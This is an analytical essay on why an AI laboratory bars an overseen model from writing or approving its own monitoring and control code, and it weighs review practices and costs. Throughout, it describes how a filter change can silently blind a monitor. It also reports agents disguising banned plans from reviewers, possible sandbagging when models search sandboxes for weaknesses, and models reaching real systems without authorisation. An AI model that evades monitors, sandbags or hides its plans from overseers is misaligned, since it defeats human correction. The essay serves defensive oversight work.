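The same way of counting may make another of Jing's results look worse than it is. Jing told three models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to seek approval before any dangerous action, and had them judge 150 of the cases five times each with no gate in place. They let through 94.7% of the attempts to get past the rules, but a model that correctly asked for approval was counted as having let the action through. The models' inconsistency is a better reason not to use a model's own judgement as the final check. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases.

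The most useful results for a code pipeline are about approvals. Jing's first version checked only the description of the approved action, so it could run a file that had changed since the approval. In two of seven end-to-end tests, the altered file deleted a decoy. Once the executor compared the file's hash with the approved one, the altered file did not run in any of the seven tests. Across the 31 cases of altered or misused approvals, the hash check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It did not block more of the attempts to get past the rules, because an approval of a bad action is still valid for that action. Separately, making approvals single-use raised the share of reuse attempts blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

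Jing found these two faults by running the system, after a review of the design had missed both. Another fault made the gate refuse every request of a certain type, which looked like strictness. A laboratory should test its release check the same way, using one practice change that should pass and several that should fail.

The log also lost records when processes wrote to it at the same time, 9.66% of them with two processes and 31.32% with eight. Making the processes take turns fixed this, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. A laboratory where many agents work at once could lose provenance records in the same way. A release check would make the loss obvious, because an approved change without a record would fail the check.

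All of this comes from a single-author preprint, with tests on one Windows computer. The benchmark covers agents' actions in general and includes no pull requests or human code reviewers. Jing also left out collusion between agents, which is what a laboratory would most need to understand before letting one model approve another's control code. The experiment gives decent support for putting checks outside the model and tying approvals to content, but no evidence on whether an independent reviewer would notice a bad filter.

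### What a machine can check

Some parts of the rule are much easier to enforce than others. The table starts with the easiest.

| Rule | What the pipeline can check | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The running program comes from approved code | The build signature and the hash | A fault in the build system itself |
| An approval covers exact content and works once | The hash and the mark that shows it was used | Whether the approver understood the change |
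| The approver is not the author or the prompter | The accounts in the record | A person who lets someone else use their account |
| The overseen model may not read the file | Account permissions and access logs | Text that a person pastes into a conversation with the model |
| The overseen model may not write the file | The author field and the accounts that agents use | Model-written text that a person submits as their own |
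| Only humans may write the setting | Whether the account belongs to a person | A number that the person got from a model |

A program can record approvals and check them against the rules because they happen inside the pipeline, but code is often written outside it. An engineer may ask the overseen model for help in a chat window, copy the answer and submit it under their own name. They might do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because they edited the text and think of it as theirs. The pull request looks the same as one the engineer wrote alone.

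A laboratory can narrow this gap by having its own coding tools fill in the author field automatically, which covers any work done through them. The pipeline can also reject changes with a blank author field, as the pseudocode does. This matters because at a company where models write most of the merged code, a change without a declared author is more likely to come from a model than from a person.

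An AI laboratory runs the models its staff use, so it could do something most companies can't: search its records of the overseen model's output for text that matches a tier 1 change. A long match would be a good reason to ask the engineer about it, but short matches would often be coincidence, since programmers write many routine lines the same way. The search can't find text from unlogged sessions, and Anthropic has had at least one employee whose AI use it did not log. Another sign that the model wrote a change is a long piece of code that appears all at once, shortly after its author discussed the same problem with the model, though neither sign is proof on its own.

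Incentives probably matter more than detection. SLSA's level 4 requires one reviewer for a change that an engineer submits as their own, but two if the same change comes from a model's account. An engineer in a hurry therefore has a reason to submit a model's change as their own. The release check above avoids this by requiring the same two people in both cases, the engineer and an independent code owner, so declaring that a model built the change doesn't add a reviewer.

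A declaration of authorship is unreliable if the engineer used the overseen model, because an honest one would block the change. Engineers are tempted to use that model because it is often the best programmer available. A laboratory can reduce the temptation by providing a good alternative, but it can't verify that the overseen model didn't write a change in the way it can verify that the model didn't approve one. It should assume that some of the model's text will get through, and make sure that the independent tests and approval are adequate even then.

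Labelling a model as co-author may also change how carefully people review the code. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, treat this as an open question, though they advise software teams to record who approved what. If reviewers read less carefully when they see only a human name, undeclared model authorship would weaken the review as well as leave the record incomplete.

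### Emergency changes

Any rule that can block a release will eventually block an urgent one. A monitor might crash overnight when no code owner is awake, or a faulty permission rule might stop engineers from shutting down an agent that is deleting files. NIST warns organisations to consider this risk before they require two people for an action that may be needed immediately.

NIST also has a control for overriding access rules. The organisation decides in advance which conditions justify an override and which roles may use it, then keeps an audit record of each use. Google's emergency procedure follows this pattern. A developer can release unreviewed code by submitting a written justification. The system stores a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes a similar override for customers,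 which leaves an entry in the audit log so that staff can review the release afterwards.

Google's procedure exists mainly to get a broken service running again. When control code breaks, a laboratory can often pause the overseen model while it repairs the code. Pausing is inconvenient and sometimes expensive, but it means most monitor failures don't require anyone to bypass the rule. A bypass makes sense only if stopping the model would itself be dangerous or the fault prevents people from stopping it. As with the US Air Force's exception for nuclear weapons, the threat should be immediate, so a product launch deadline wouldn't qualify.

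A reasonable policy would try the options below in order. The time limits are judgements, chosen partly because Google's repeat check runs daily.

| Emergency response | Who may authorise it | Time limit | Review afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause the overseen model | Any engineer on call | Until the repaired control passes the normal checks | Ordinary code review of the repair |
| Restore the last approved version of the control | One named person from the safety team | 24 hours | A code owner decides whether to keep it |
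| Release an unreviewed fix | Two named people, neither of whom may rely on the overseen model's advice | 24 hours | Full review of the exact code, and a search of everything the model did in the meantime |

No model should be able to authorise any of these except the pause. An agent that asks for an urgent exception may have a good reason, but the request should go to someone who isn't working with it on the task. Jing points out that people can be talked into giving an agent wider access, but did not measure how often.

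The time limit should take effect automatically. Google's daily check notifies a service's owners when an emergency release is still running, and the owners then have to act. For control code, the pipeline could pause the overseen model after 24 hours unless someone has approved the exact code that is running. Otherwise a temporary fix could easily become permanent, because nobody has a pressing reason to revisit the fix once the monitor is working again.

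Logging has to continue throughout the emergency. If a monitor is down for six hours but the logs are complete, staff can run the repaired monitor on those six hours and find what it missed.

When an emergency release skips two-person review, the provenance record should show the gap. Under SLSA, a lapse in a control ends any claim of continuous enforcement, and a new claim can start only from a later version. A laboratory that used an emergency release in June couldn't claim unbroken two-person review for the whole year. It could give the dates on which the control lapsed and resumed, and auditors could count the lapses.

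## Reviewing a change to control code

A release check can confirm that a code owner approved the exact text of a change, but not that the code owner understood it. A careful approval and a hurried one leave the same record. For tier 1 files, the control code itself, a sensible review would go in this order:

1. Read the changed code with the builder's explanation hidden, and write down in a sentence or two what it does.
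2. Compare that description with the requirement that a person wrote before the builder started.
3. Work out what the monitor will no longer see, or what a permission setting will no longer block.
4. Run tests that the builder did not write, after checking that those tests can fail.
5. Read the builder's explanation, look for anything that conflicts with the earlier steps, and decide.

Take the filter for failed software installations again. The engineer's requirement is to discard a flag if a failed installation is the only thing the monitor objected to. The builder model writes:

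```
if flag.reason == "failed installation":
    discard(flag)
```

In its explanation, the builder writes that the filter discards only flags labelled as failed installations, that researchers will receive 40% fewer flags, and that the existing tests pass. All of this is true, but the monitor, whose code is in another file, records only the first reason it finds for a flag. If an agent fails to install a program and then switches off a permission check to try again, the monitor labels the flag "failed installation" and the filter discards it.

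A reviewer who starts from the explanation will probably check whether the code does what the builder claims, and find that it does. The third step is more likely to expose the fault, because the reviewer has to find out what else a flag with that label might contain. The reviewer can run the old filters and the new one on last week's flags. If the old filters let through 50 and the new one lets through 30, the reviewer can read all 20 that would disappear. An ordinary week may not contain a serious case, so the reviewer also needs planted transcripts, including one with both a failed installation and a disabled permission check.

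### Hiding the explanation

Agents usually submit code with an explanation of what they did and why. In an analysis covered by Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI argue that reviewers tend to go along with the agent's stated intent, which makes the review less independent even when the reviewer is skilled. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) raises a similar concern about generated descriptions that look authoritative. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis relies on public documents and the 2026 paper is a design proposal, so neither shows how many faults reviewers miss this way.

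Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to deal with this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They wrote a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. RobotCorp makes robots that share a workspace with people and wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

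Under the RobotCorp safety case, two people review every safety-relevant change. The reviewing engineer can't be the one who prompted the agent, and doesn't see the agent's explanation during the first reading. These rules are an untested proposal. A team of four developed the safety case through role-play over 12 weeks, and the evidence for the rules is still marked "to be gathered".

That evidence would come from a trial in which only one of two groups of reviewers sees the agent's explanation. The trial would measure how many flaws each group catches and whether reviewers catch fewer as they work through more changes. An AI laboratory could run it fairly cheaply by planting flaws in the changes. If reviewers caught 60% of flaws with the explanation and 75% without it, about 150 reviews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

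Barrett and colleagues also list reasons why their rules might fail. Hiding the agent's explanation keeps it from influencing reviewers, but it doesn't help them find a well-hidden fault, which could get past two independent people. The pull request description can also steer a reviewer's attention, even when the fuller explanation is hidden. A laboratory could therefore hide the title, description, commit messages and code comments when the reviewer first looks at the change, since the builder may have written all of them. The reviewer could still learn the change's purpose from the human-written requirement.

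The builder's explanation is more useful after the reviewer has described the change themselves. If the explanation includes an effect that the reviewer's description left out, the reviewer has missed something. If the reviewer can't find one of the explained effects in the code, the builder may have misdescribed its work.

A careful review of one change can miss harm that comes from several changes together. The RobotCorp case assumes an adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can spread a harmful change over any number of pull requests. Barrett and colleagues propose analysing the agent's whole history of contributions and testing that analysis with attacks split across two to five pull requests. They acknowledge that this control has no standard precedent, so nobody knows yet how well it should perform.

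A simpler version for control code shows the reviewer everything that has changed in the file since its last full review, alongside the latest edit. If eight successive edits each cut a monitor's sampling rate by a tenth, the rate would fall from 25% to below 11%, but a reviewer who saw only one of those edits might reasonably call it minor.

### Tests that can fail

In the RobotCorp case, tests the agent writes while coding and tools it helped build don't count as evidence until someone has independently checked what they show. Both may miss the same problems the agent misses. According to Help Net Security, the Oxford and SaferAI researchers expect this problem to grow as agent-written tests build up in the codebase and reviewers start using them to judge what is normal.

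Independent tests can mislead too. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied a working platform for a healthcare practice that Claude models had built for an operator with no formal software engineering training. They interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records. She could try out a page or workflow before release, which worked well for anything she could see. Assurance failed most clearly for backups, audits, the completeness of monitoring and automated recovery, which she could judge only through reports from other software.

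The table matches the incidents to control-code equivalents, which are hypothetical.

| On the healthcare platform | The same fault in control code | What a reviewer can ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup monitors checked that intermediate steps had happened, without confirming that a usable backup existed | A test confirms that the filter ran, but not that a planted warning reached a researcher | A test of the final outcome |
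| An audit stopped running and reported no failure | The monitor stops reading transcripts and the alert channel goes quiet | A regular signal that the monitor has run, and an alert when the signal stops |
| A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result | Of 100 planted transcripts, 90 return a result and pass, and the report shows 100% | The number of results expected, next to the number received |
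| A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations | An automatic repair keeps restarting a slow but healthy monitor | A limit on automatic repairs before a person has to step in |

Most failures in control code are silent, so trying out a new version gives a reviewer much less information than it would for ordinary software.

The operator recreated each failure on purpose and confirmed that the corresponding test failed. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. A reviewer of the installation filter could temporarily replace it with one that discards every flag. If the tests still pass, they don't detect discarded flags.

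This is a single case with one operator, one platform and no comparison group. The operator helped create both the system and its checks, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that this may have made the account too favourable. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the builder, so they may have shared its blind spots. The study can't show how common these failures are, or whether the operator's checks reduced the number of defects.

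A frontier laboratory's trained engineers might notice some of these faults sooner, but the flag that switched off Anthropic's biological classifiers and their logging stayed on for almost a year.

### How much people can review

All of this takes longer than skimming a pull request, and the best evidence on whether people will find the time isn't encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

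The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

Human reviewers also commented less often. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with only a silent approval stayed near 50%. Among the pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment therefore fell from roughly 44% to 31%.

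The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove carelessness, since a good change may need no comment, but reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and dealt with the extra work by approving it.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed about the same, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. They point out that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. The measures would be especially weak for control code, because engineers undo a change only when someone notices it was wrong.

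In the study, AI-written pull requests after the June 2025 goal were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. Review became scarcer for both kinds of code, so a large number of unrelated AI-written changes could reduce the attention that control code gets. A laboratory could prevent this by giving tier 1 changes their own queue, with named reviewers whose time it sets aside and pays for.

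This was one company with no limits on its AI spending, but there is similar evidence from open-source projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments on the rest. Some maintainers may have read the changes without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI, changes from contributors who didn't own the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. A laboratory that requires a code owner's approval would avoid the worst of these lapses in review.

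Recorded human involvement may not be independent review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people often steered or supervised the agent instead of reviewing its code themselves. This could break the rule that whoever prompts the builder cannot also be the independent approver. A code owner who sends the installation filter back because it discards too much is still reviewing. But if they tell the builder how to rewrite it over several rounds, they have become a prompter, and someone else should approve the result.

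Frontier laboratories seem to be moving the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." It also describes a post by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, that puts Anthropic at a stage where code review is automatic and people step in only for exceptions. If that describes the whole company, its practice has changed a great deal since February, when it required a person to review every change to its shared codebases.

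### What a second model can add

Because human attention is so scarce, a laboratory should accept help from a model that finds bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find bugs, using 1,000 review tasks built from 98 open-source projects. Each task contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half.

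The best reviewing agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2% of those they had missed.

Human reviewers and the agent together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, because the benchmark was built so that people caught half of them, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half. The correlation between human and model misses is about 0.17, which is decent evidence that people and models still overlook fairly different things. The figure depends partly on the even split between the two kinds of bug, and the benchmark leaves out any bug that nobody found. It also doesn't count false alarms.

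Review of the same set of bugs was less thorough without a person: the model alone missed 28.1% of them, while human reviewers and the model together missed 17.9%.

Yang and colleagues also found that agents did worse on large changes, on changes meant to fix a bug, and on bugs that a reviewer couldn't see from the changed lines alone. The agents' detection rates fell by up to 25.5% on two private codebases from one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The fault in the installation filter isn't visible in the changed lines either, because it depends on how the monitor labels its flags in another file. A model that saw only the two new lines would have little chance of finding it.

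A laboratory can improve those odds by giving the reviewing model the relevant files and prompting it to explore them. In the experiment, such prompts raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. The reviewing model must be allowed to read these files, which rules out the overseen model. Some agents relied on misleading pull request descriptions or code comments, so the pipeline should hide the builder's explanation from the model as well during its first pass.

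The model can review the change while the person is reading it, but the pipeline should hold back the model's comments until the person has recorded an opinion. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time, because the model's comments had redirected their attention. Newer models may do better, but showing the comments second has little downside.

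Monitoring the builder's session can also help. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses a model to read about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the results arrive about 30 minutes later. By then, a reviewer may already have approved the change. A tier 1 change can usually wait half an hour, so the pipeline could require the monitor's result before anyone approves.

This doesn't justify counting the model's verdict as the human's. The 71.9% comes from honest mistakes, so it doesn't show how often a model would catch a fault that another model had hidden on purpose. A model reviewer may also share the builder's errors or aims. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. If a model's approval could replace a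 person's, the person would have less reason to feel accountable.

The healthcare operator's division of labour seems about right for changes to control code. She let agents review the code and raise problems, and she asked models from several companies for independent advice on difficult decisions, but she alone decided what went into the live system. For tier 1 files, a model's objection could hold up a change until a person answers it in writing.

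### When the reviewer can't follow the change

Sometimes a change passes every test but the reviewer still doesn't understand it. Bodkin and colleagues think approval is meaningless in that case. They propose comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance. If those people can't explain it, the laboratory would pause any release that depends on the work until they can.

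The safety case by Barrett and colleagues depends much less on the reviewer. It relies on checking every change, running the checks where the agent can't reach them, and using tools that don't all miss the same faults. It doesn't assume that a person can outsmart the agent. Nobody has yet shown that either approach works at a laboratory.

Barrett and colleagues' approach is more realistic for a codebase of millions of lines written mostly by models, because no group of people could explain all of it. Bodkin and colleagues' standard looks achievable for Tier 1, which is a much smaller part of the code and has many short files. Before approving the installation filter, the code owner should be able to tell a colleague, without a model's help, which flags the filter discards and which it keeps. If the code owner can't, they should send the change back and ask for something simpler, even though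 the tests pass. The simpler version might use two plain conditions instead of a clever scoring rule and produce a few more false alarms each week.

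## What the rule costs in usefulness

Barring a model from writing its own control code slows that work down, because the laboratory loses the help of what is often its best programmer. Barring the model from approving changes to the code takes up reviewers' time. The delay depends on how good the model is, and the review time depends mainly on the number of changes, so it helps to calculate them separately.

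### Writing control code without the model

Suppose control code takes up a share *s* of a laboratory's engineering hours when the overseen model helps with everything, and the model lets engineers work *k* times as fast. If people have to write the control code without any model, that share takes *k* times as long. Total labour goes from 1 to (1 − *s*) + *sk*, which equals

1 + *s*(*k* − 1)

The rule adds more engineering time as models improve. Suppose a laboratory spends 5 of every 100 engineering hours on control code. At *k* = 2, those 5 hours become 10, and the total rises to 105, an increase of 5%. At *k* = 10, they become 50, and the total rises to 145, an increase of 45%. Control code then takes about a third of all engineering time, up from a twentieth.

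A substitute builder, a different model that is allowed to write the control code, can greatly reduce the extra labour. If the substitute makes engineers *j* times as fast as they are alone, total labour is multiplied by 1 + *s*(*k*/*j* − 1). The two speeds affect this result only through their ratio, so the extra labour stays constant as long as both speeds rise by the same proportion.

| Who writes the control code (illustrative) | Extra labour at *k* = 2 | At *k* = 5 | At *k* = 10 |
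| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People only, *s* = 5% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| People only, *s* = 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Substitute half as fast as the overseen model, *s* = 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Substitute 80% as fast, *s* = 5% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 1.25% |

The formula counts only engineers' hours and treats them as the bottleneck. It also assumes that the model speeds up all work equally, that the amount of control code stays the same, and that people haven't become slower at working without the model. The last assumption will become less plausible the longer engineers rely on models.

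Nobody has published a good estimate of *k* for control code. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That would put the loss of usefulness in the example below 5%. But research also involves waiting for experiments and making decisions, so *k* for programming alone could be higher.

The speedup, *k*, could also be lower than it looks to an engineer watching a model write code. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, found from interviews and other qualitative evidence that software engineers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it. Control code needs careful checking whoever writes it. Suppose a change takes ten hours to write by hand and four to check, and the model cuts the writing to one hour. The job then takes 5 hours instead of 14, so *k* is 2.8 rather than 10. With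 *s* still at 5% of hours, the extra labour is 9%. If the model wrote the code instantly, *k* would rise only to 3.5 and the extra labour to 12.5%.

So the 45% figure applies only if the model speeds up checking as much as writing, which a laboratory shouldn't allow for tier 1 files. Slow checking means control code takes a larger share of hours than of lines, so a laboratory should measure *s* in hours.

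*k* is close to 1 for short settings such as sampling rates, so a substitute builder saves the most on longer programs such as filters and scoring code.

### Paying for approval

The reviewer time needed to meet the approval bar is the number of changes times the number of reviewers per change times the hours each reviewer spends on a change. For example, if 200 changes a week each need two reviewers for 30 minutes, review takes 200 hours a week, the work of five full-time people.

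Human researchers in Anthropic's automated-researcher study, described below, earned $150 an hour. At that rate, the review costs $30,000 a week, which a frontier laboratory can afford. Finding enough reviewers is harder, because they need to know the monitor well and nobody can review code carefully for 40 hours a week. If each reviewer spends ten hours a week on it, the laboratory needs 20.

If the laboratory already reviews its code, the rule adds only about 100 hours, because one of the two readings would have happened anyway. But the number of changes tends to grow once models write them. If it tripled, as pull requests did at the company studied by He and colleagues, reviewing the changes in the example would take 15 full-time people. Teams in the survey reported in Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) already say that the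 volume of generated changes slows their reviews.

Automated checks also create work. Jing's full system denied 11.1% of legitimate tasks. If a release check wrongly blocked the same share of changes, someone would have to sort out about 22 of the 200 every week.

### Keeping the best engineer away

A more serious objection is that the rule could make a laboratory less safe. Control code is hard to write, and the overseen model may be better at it than any person or model that could replace it. A laboratory that bars the overseen model from this work might end up with a monitor that has more bugs and takes longer to build.

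The size of the effect depends on the gap in skill between the two models. Suppose, again for illustration, that after review the overseen model leaves a serious fault in 1% of changes and the substitute does so in 3%. Over 200 changes, the substitute would leave four more serious faults on average. The authorship bar would then be worth having only if it prevented at least four equally serious cases of bias or sabotage. There is little evidence of sabotage by current models, so with a gap that large, the objection would probably be right.

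The comparison favors the rule slightly more than this suggests, because honest faults can make a monitor either too strict or too lenient. When a monitor is too strict, staff notice the false alarms and fix it. A biased or sabotaged change would more often make the monitor too lenient, which nobody notices.

Oversight may also fall behind if a laboratory uses its best model to build the next model but not to build the monitors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether models could speed up AI safety work as much as they speed up the development of new models.

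The best evidence for the objection is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in Anthropic's Fellows Program. They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The target models were small (2 to 7 billion parameters) and came from other developers.

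For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and coded it. It then trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. The agents saw their scores on several public benchmarks but never the test questions. Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents and also ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to get another to misbehave over several turns.

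On the hidden benchmark, the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

The human comparison is weaker than it looks from those two numbers. Twenty-eight researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

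The methods also had a side effect: they made the target models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The evaluator did not reject these drops because its check for lost ability was too coarse to reject any smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. Most of the 39 involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Eight involved trying to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer, though none of the disguised plans reached the top three for its problem. The reviewer was also Opus 4.8, so it would not count as independent under the rule for tier 1 files.

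The study supports the claim that current models can do useful safety work, at least where a benchmark can measure success. It provides less evidence about control code, because the agents wrote training methods rather than monitors, and much of the difficulty with monitors lies in cases that no benchmark covers.

An authorship bar would also have allowed nearly all of this work, because Opus 4.8 was improving other developers' models and its own monitors weren't involved. So the study shows that a strong model is useful for safety work, not that it should write its own oversight.

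A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to testing a substitute builder. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, prepare training data to fix misbehaviour in an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on the Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

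This is encouraging for anyone who wants a slightly weaker model to do the work. But the result comes from one run on a version that had already had some alignment training, and the two models are close in ability. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview was a bigger jump over Opus 4.6 than earlier releases were over their predecessors. After a jump like that, the older model would be a worse substitute, so the laboratory would have the most reason to use the new model when it knew the least about it.

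### Letting the model find flaws

A laboratory can get much of the overseen model's help without letting it approve or release anything. The model searches for flaws and suggests fixes. Another party decides which flaws are real and writes the changes, and an independent person approves them.

Mythos Preview already searches Anthropic's sandboxes for weaknesses, and Anthropic concedes that the sandboxes are sometimes misconfigured in ways that could let a model that capable escape. An engineer can easily check a reported weakness by trying to exploit it, so the model's motives for reporting it don't matter much.

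Anthropic similarly got useful help from a model while leaving the decision to people. According to The Next Web, the company gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of its August risk report misrepresented or left out what the company knew. In 24 minutes, the model noted that it was a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models and made three criticisms, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said two of them would have deserved more work if there had been time.

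Fixes suggested by the overseen model need more care than flaws it reports, because a suggestion can steer the design. As with the sampling rate, someone else should do the analysis that justifies the change.

This reply to the objection fails if the model holds back what it finds. Anthropic expects Mythos Preview would be "somewhat likely to fail" to break out of its sandboxes, but only if the model hasn't been consistently sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) when searching for weaknesses. An engineer can confirm a reported flaw by reproducing it, but a report of no flaws is much weaker evidence that the sandbox is sound.

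Sandbagging would also be hard to detect. Anthropic thinks that low-level sandbagging is simple enough to need no written reasoning, so its monitors would have nothing to find. It rates monitoring as only a weak protection against sandbagging. A laboratory can't rely on audits to establish that its model wouldn't sandbag, either. After investigating its models' unauthorised access to real systems in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

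Having two models search for weaknesses gives a partial check. Suppose the overseen model finds 20 weaknesses, another company's model finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The overseen model has found two thirds of the other model's 15. If the searches are independent, it has probably found about two thirds of all the weaknesses, so the total would be about 30. The two lists together contain 25, which leaves about five that neither model found.

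If the overseen model withheld flaws that the other model found easily, the small overlap between their findings would be a warning sign. But shared blind spots would make the estimate too low, and the estimate can't reveal a flaw that only the overseen model can find.

The arrangement also can't cover files that the overseen model isn't allowed to read, such as a monitor's instructions. The laboratory has to find another searcher for those files or go without one.

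The hardest case is when only the overseen model can write a working fix. The laboratory could then fall back on the specification rule for that one change. If nobody else can understand the fix, it would be better to limit what the model can access until the laboratory has a control that people can understand.

### What slower approval bought elsewhere

Ordinary software companies have long argued about separate approval, and some of their evidence seems to count against it. DORA, a research programme on software delivery now part of Google Cloud, surveyed professionals about how their organisations approve changes. In DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if a committee or senior manager outside the team had to approve significant changes.

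DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with a lower change failure rate, the share of changes that cause a problem in the running service and need repair. Its data instead supported the view that more approvals slow releases down, so teams release larger, riskier batches less often.

These are associations from a survey, and the causation could be reversed. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so some of the slow companies may have created committees because they were already struggling. Banks, hospitals and government agencies also have more rules to follow and may be slower for other reasons.

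The finding is compatible with separation of duties. DORA agrees that no individual should control a process from end to end, and recommends that another team member approve each change during code review. It objects to approval by people who don't work closely with the code. DORA also suggests automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold. A laboratory could likewise automatically block any change that lowers the share of planted harmful transcripts its monitor catches.

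DORA's guidance page, *Streamlining change approval*, still bases this advice on the 2019 survey, which predates coding agents. DORA's newer *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed people in June and July 2025, describes AI as an amplifier of an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. According to Google Cloud (2025), the report found that a larger volume of changes leads to instability unless a company has strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. This finding supports checking changes well, but doesn't show who should check them.

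DORA's failure measure works poorly when a change's author may have an interest in the outcome. It counts changes that visibly go wrong, so a change that made a monitor miss more harmful actions would usually count as a success. Accountants don't judge the practice of having different people pay bills and check bank statements by how quickly payments go out, a measure that would make it look like a waste of time.

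The advice about how to organise approval does seem to carry over. A colleague who works on the monitor every day is as independent of the model as a weekly committee and, unlike the committee, knows the code. The colleague may want to meet the same deadline as the author, which is a reason to have the safety team own the files, but not to send every change to senior management. DORA also warns against treating all changes alike, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the ones that matter. The three tiers are meant to prevent that.

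### When a monitor needs repair now

Delay does the most harm when a control has already failed. DORA recommends making the regular approval process fast and reliable enough to use for emergencies. For a laboratory, this mostly means making sure someone is available to give approval.

Suppose a monitor breaks at 2 a.m., and an engineer using the overseen model could repair it in an hour. At *k* = 10, an engineer working alone would need ten hours. An engineer using a substitute half as fast as the overseen model would need two, so the authorship bar adds an hour. But if the only code owner starts work at 9 a.m., the repair is ready at 4 a.m. and waits five hours for approval. Putting code owners on a night rota would save more time than letting the overseen model write the repair.

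If the laboratory pauses the overseen model until the monitor works again, it loses work rather than safety. The seven hours from 2 a.m. to 9 a.m. are about 1% of a month. Losing that much occasionally is acceptable, but a laboratory whose monitor breaks every few days will be tempted to stop pausing. It should make the monitor more reliable before loosening the approval rule.

Repair is often a small part of the time a system is exposed. The Next Web describes a second failure, on the platforms where Anthropic's outside contractors work. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned tasks, including Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access route had been open for several weeks. Waiting an extra hour for approval would have added little to the exposure,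 and a working alert in the first week would have prevented most of it.

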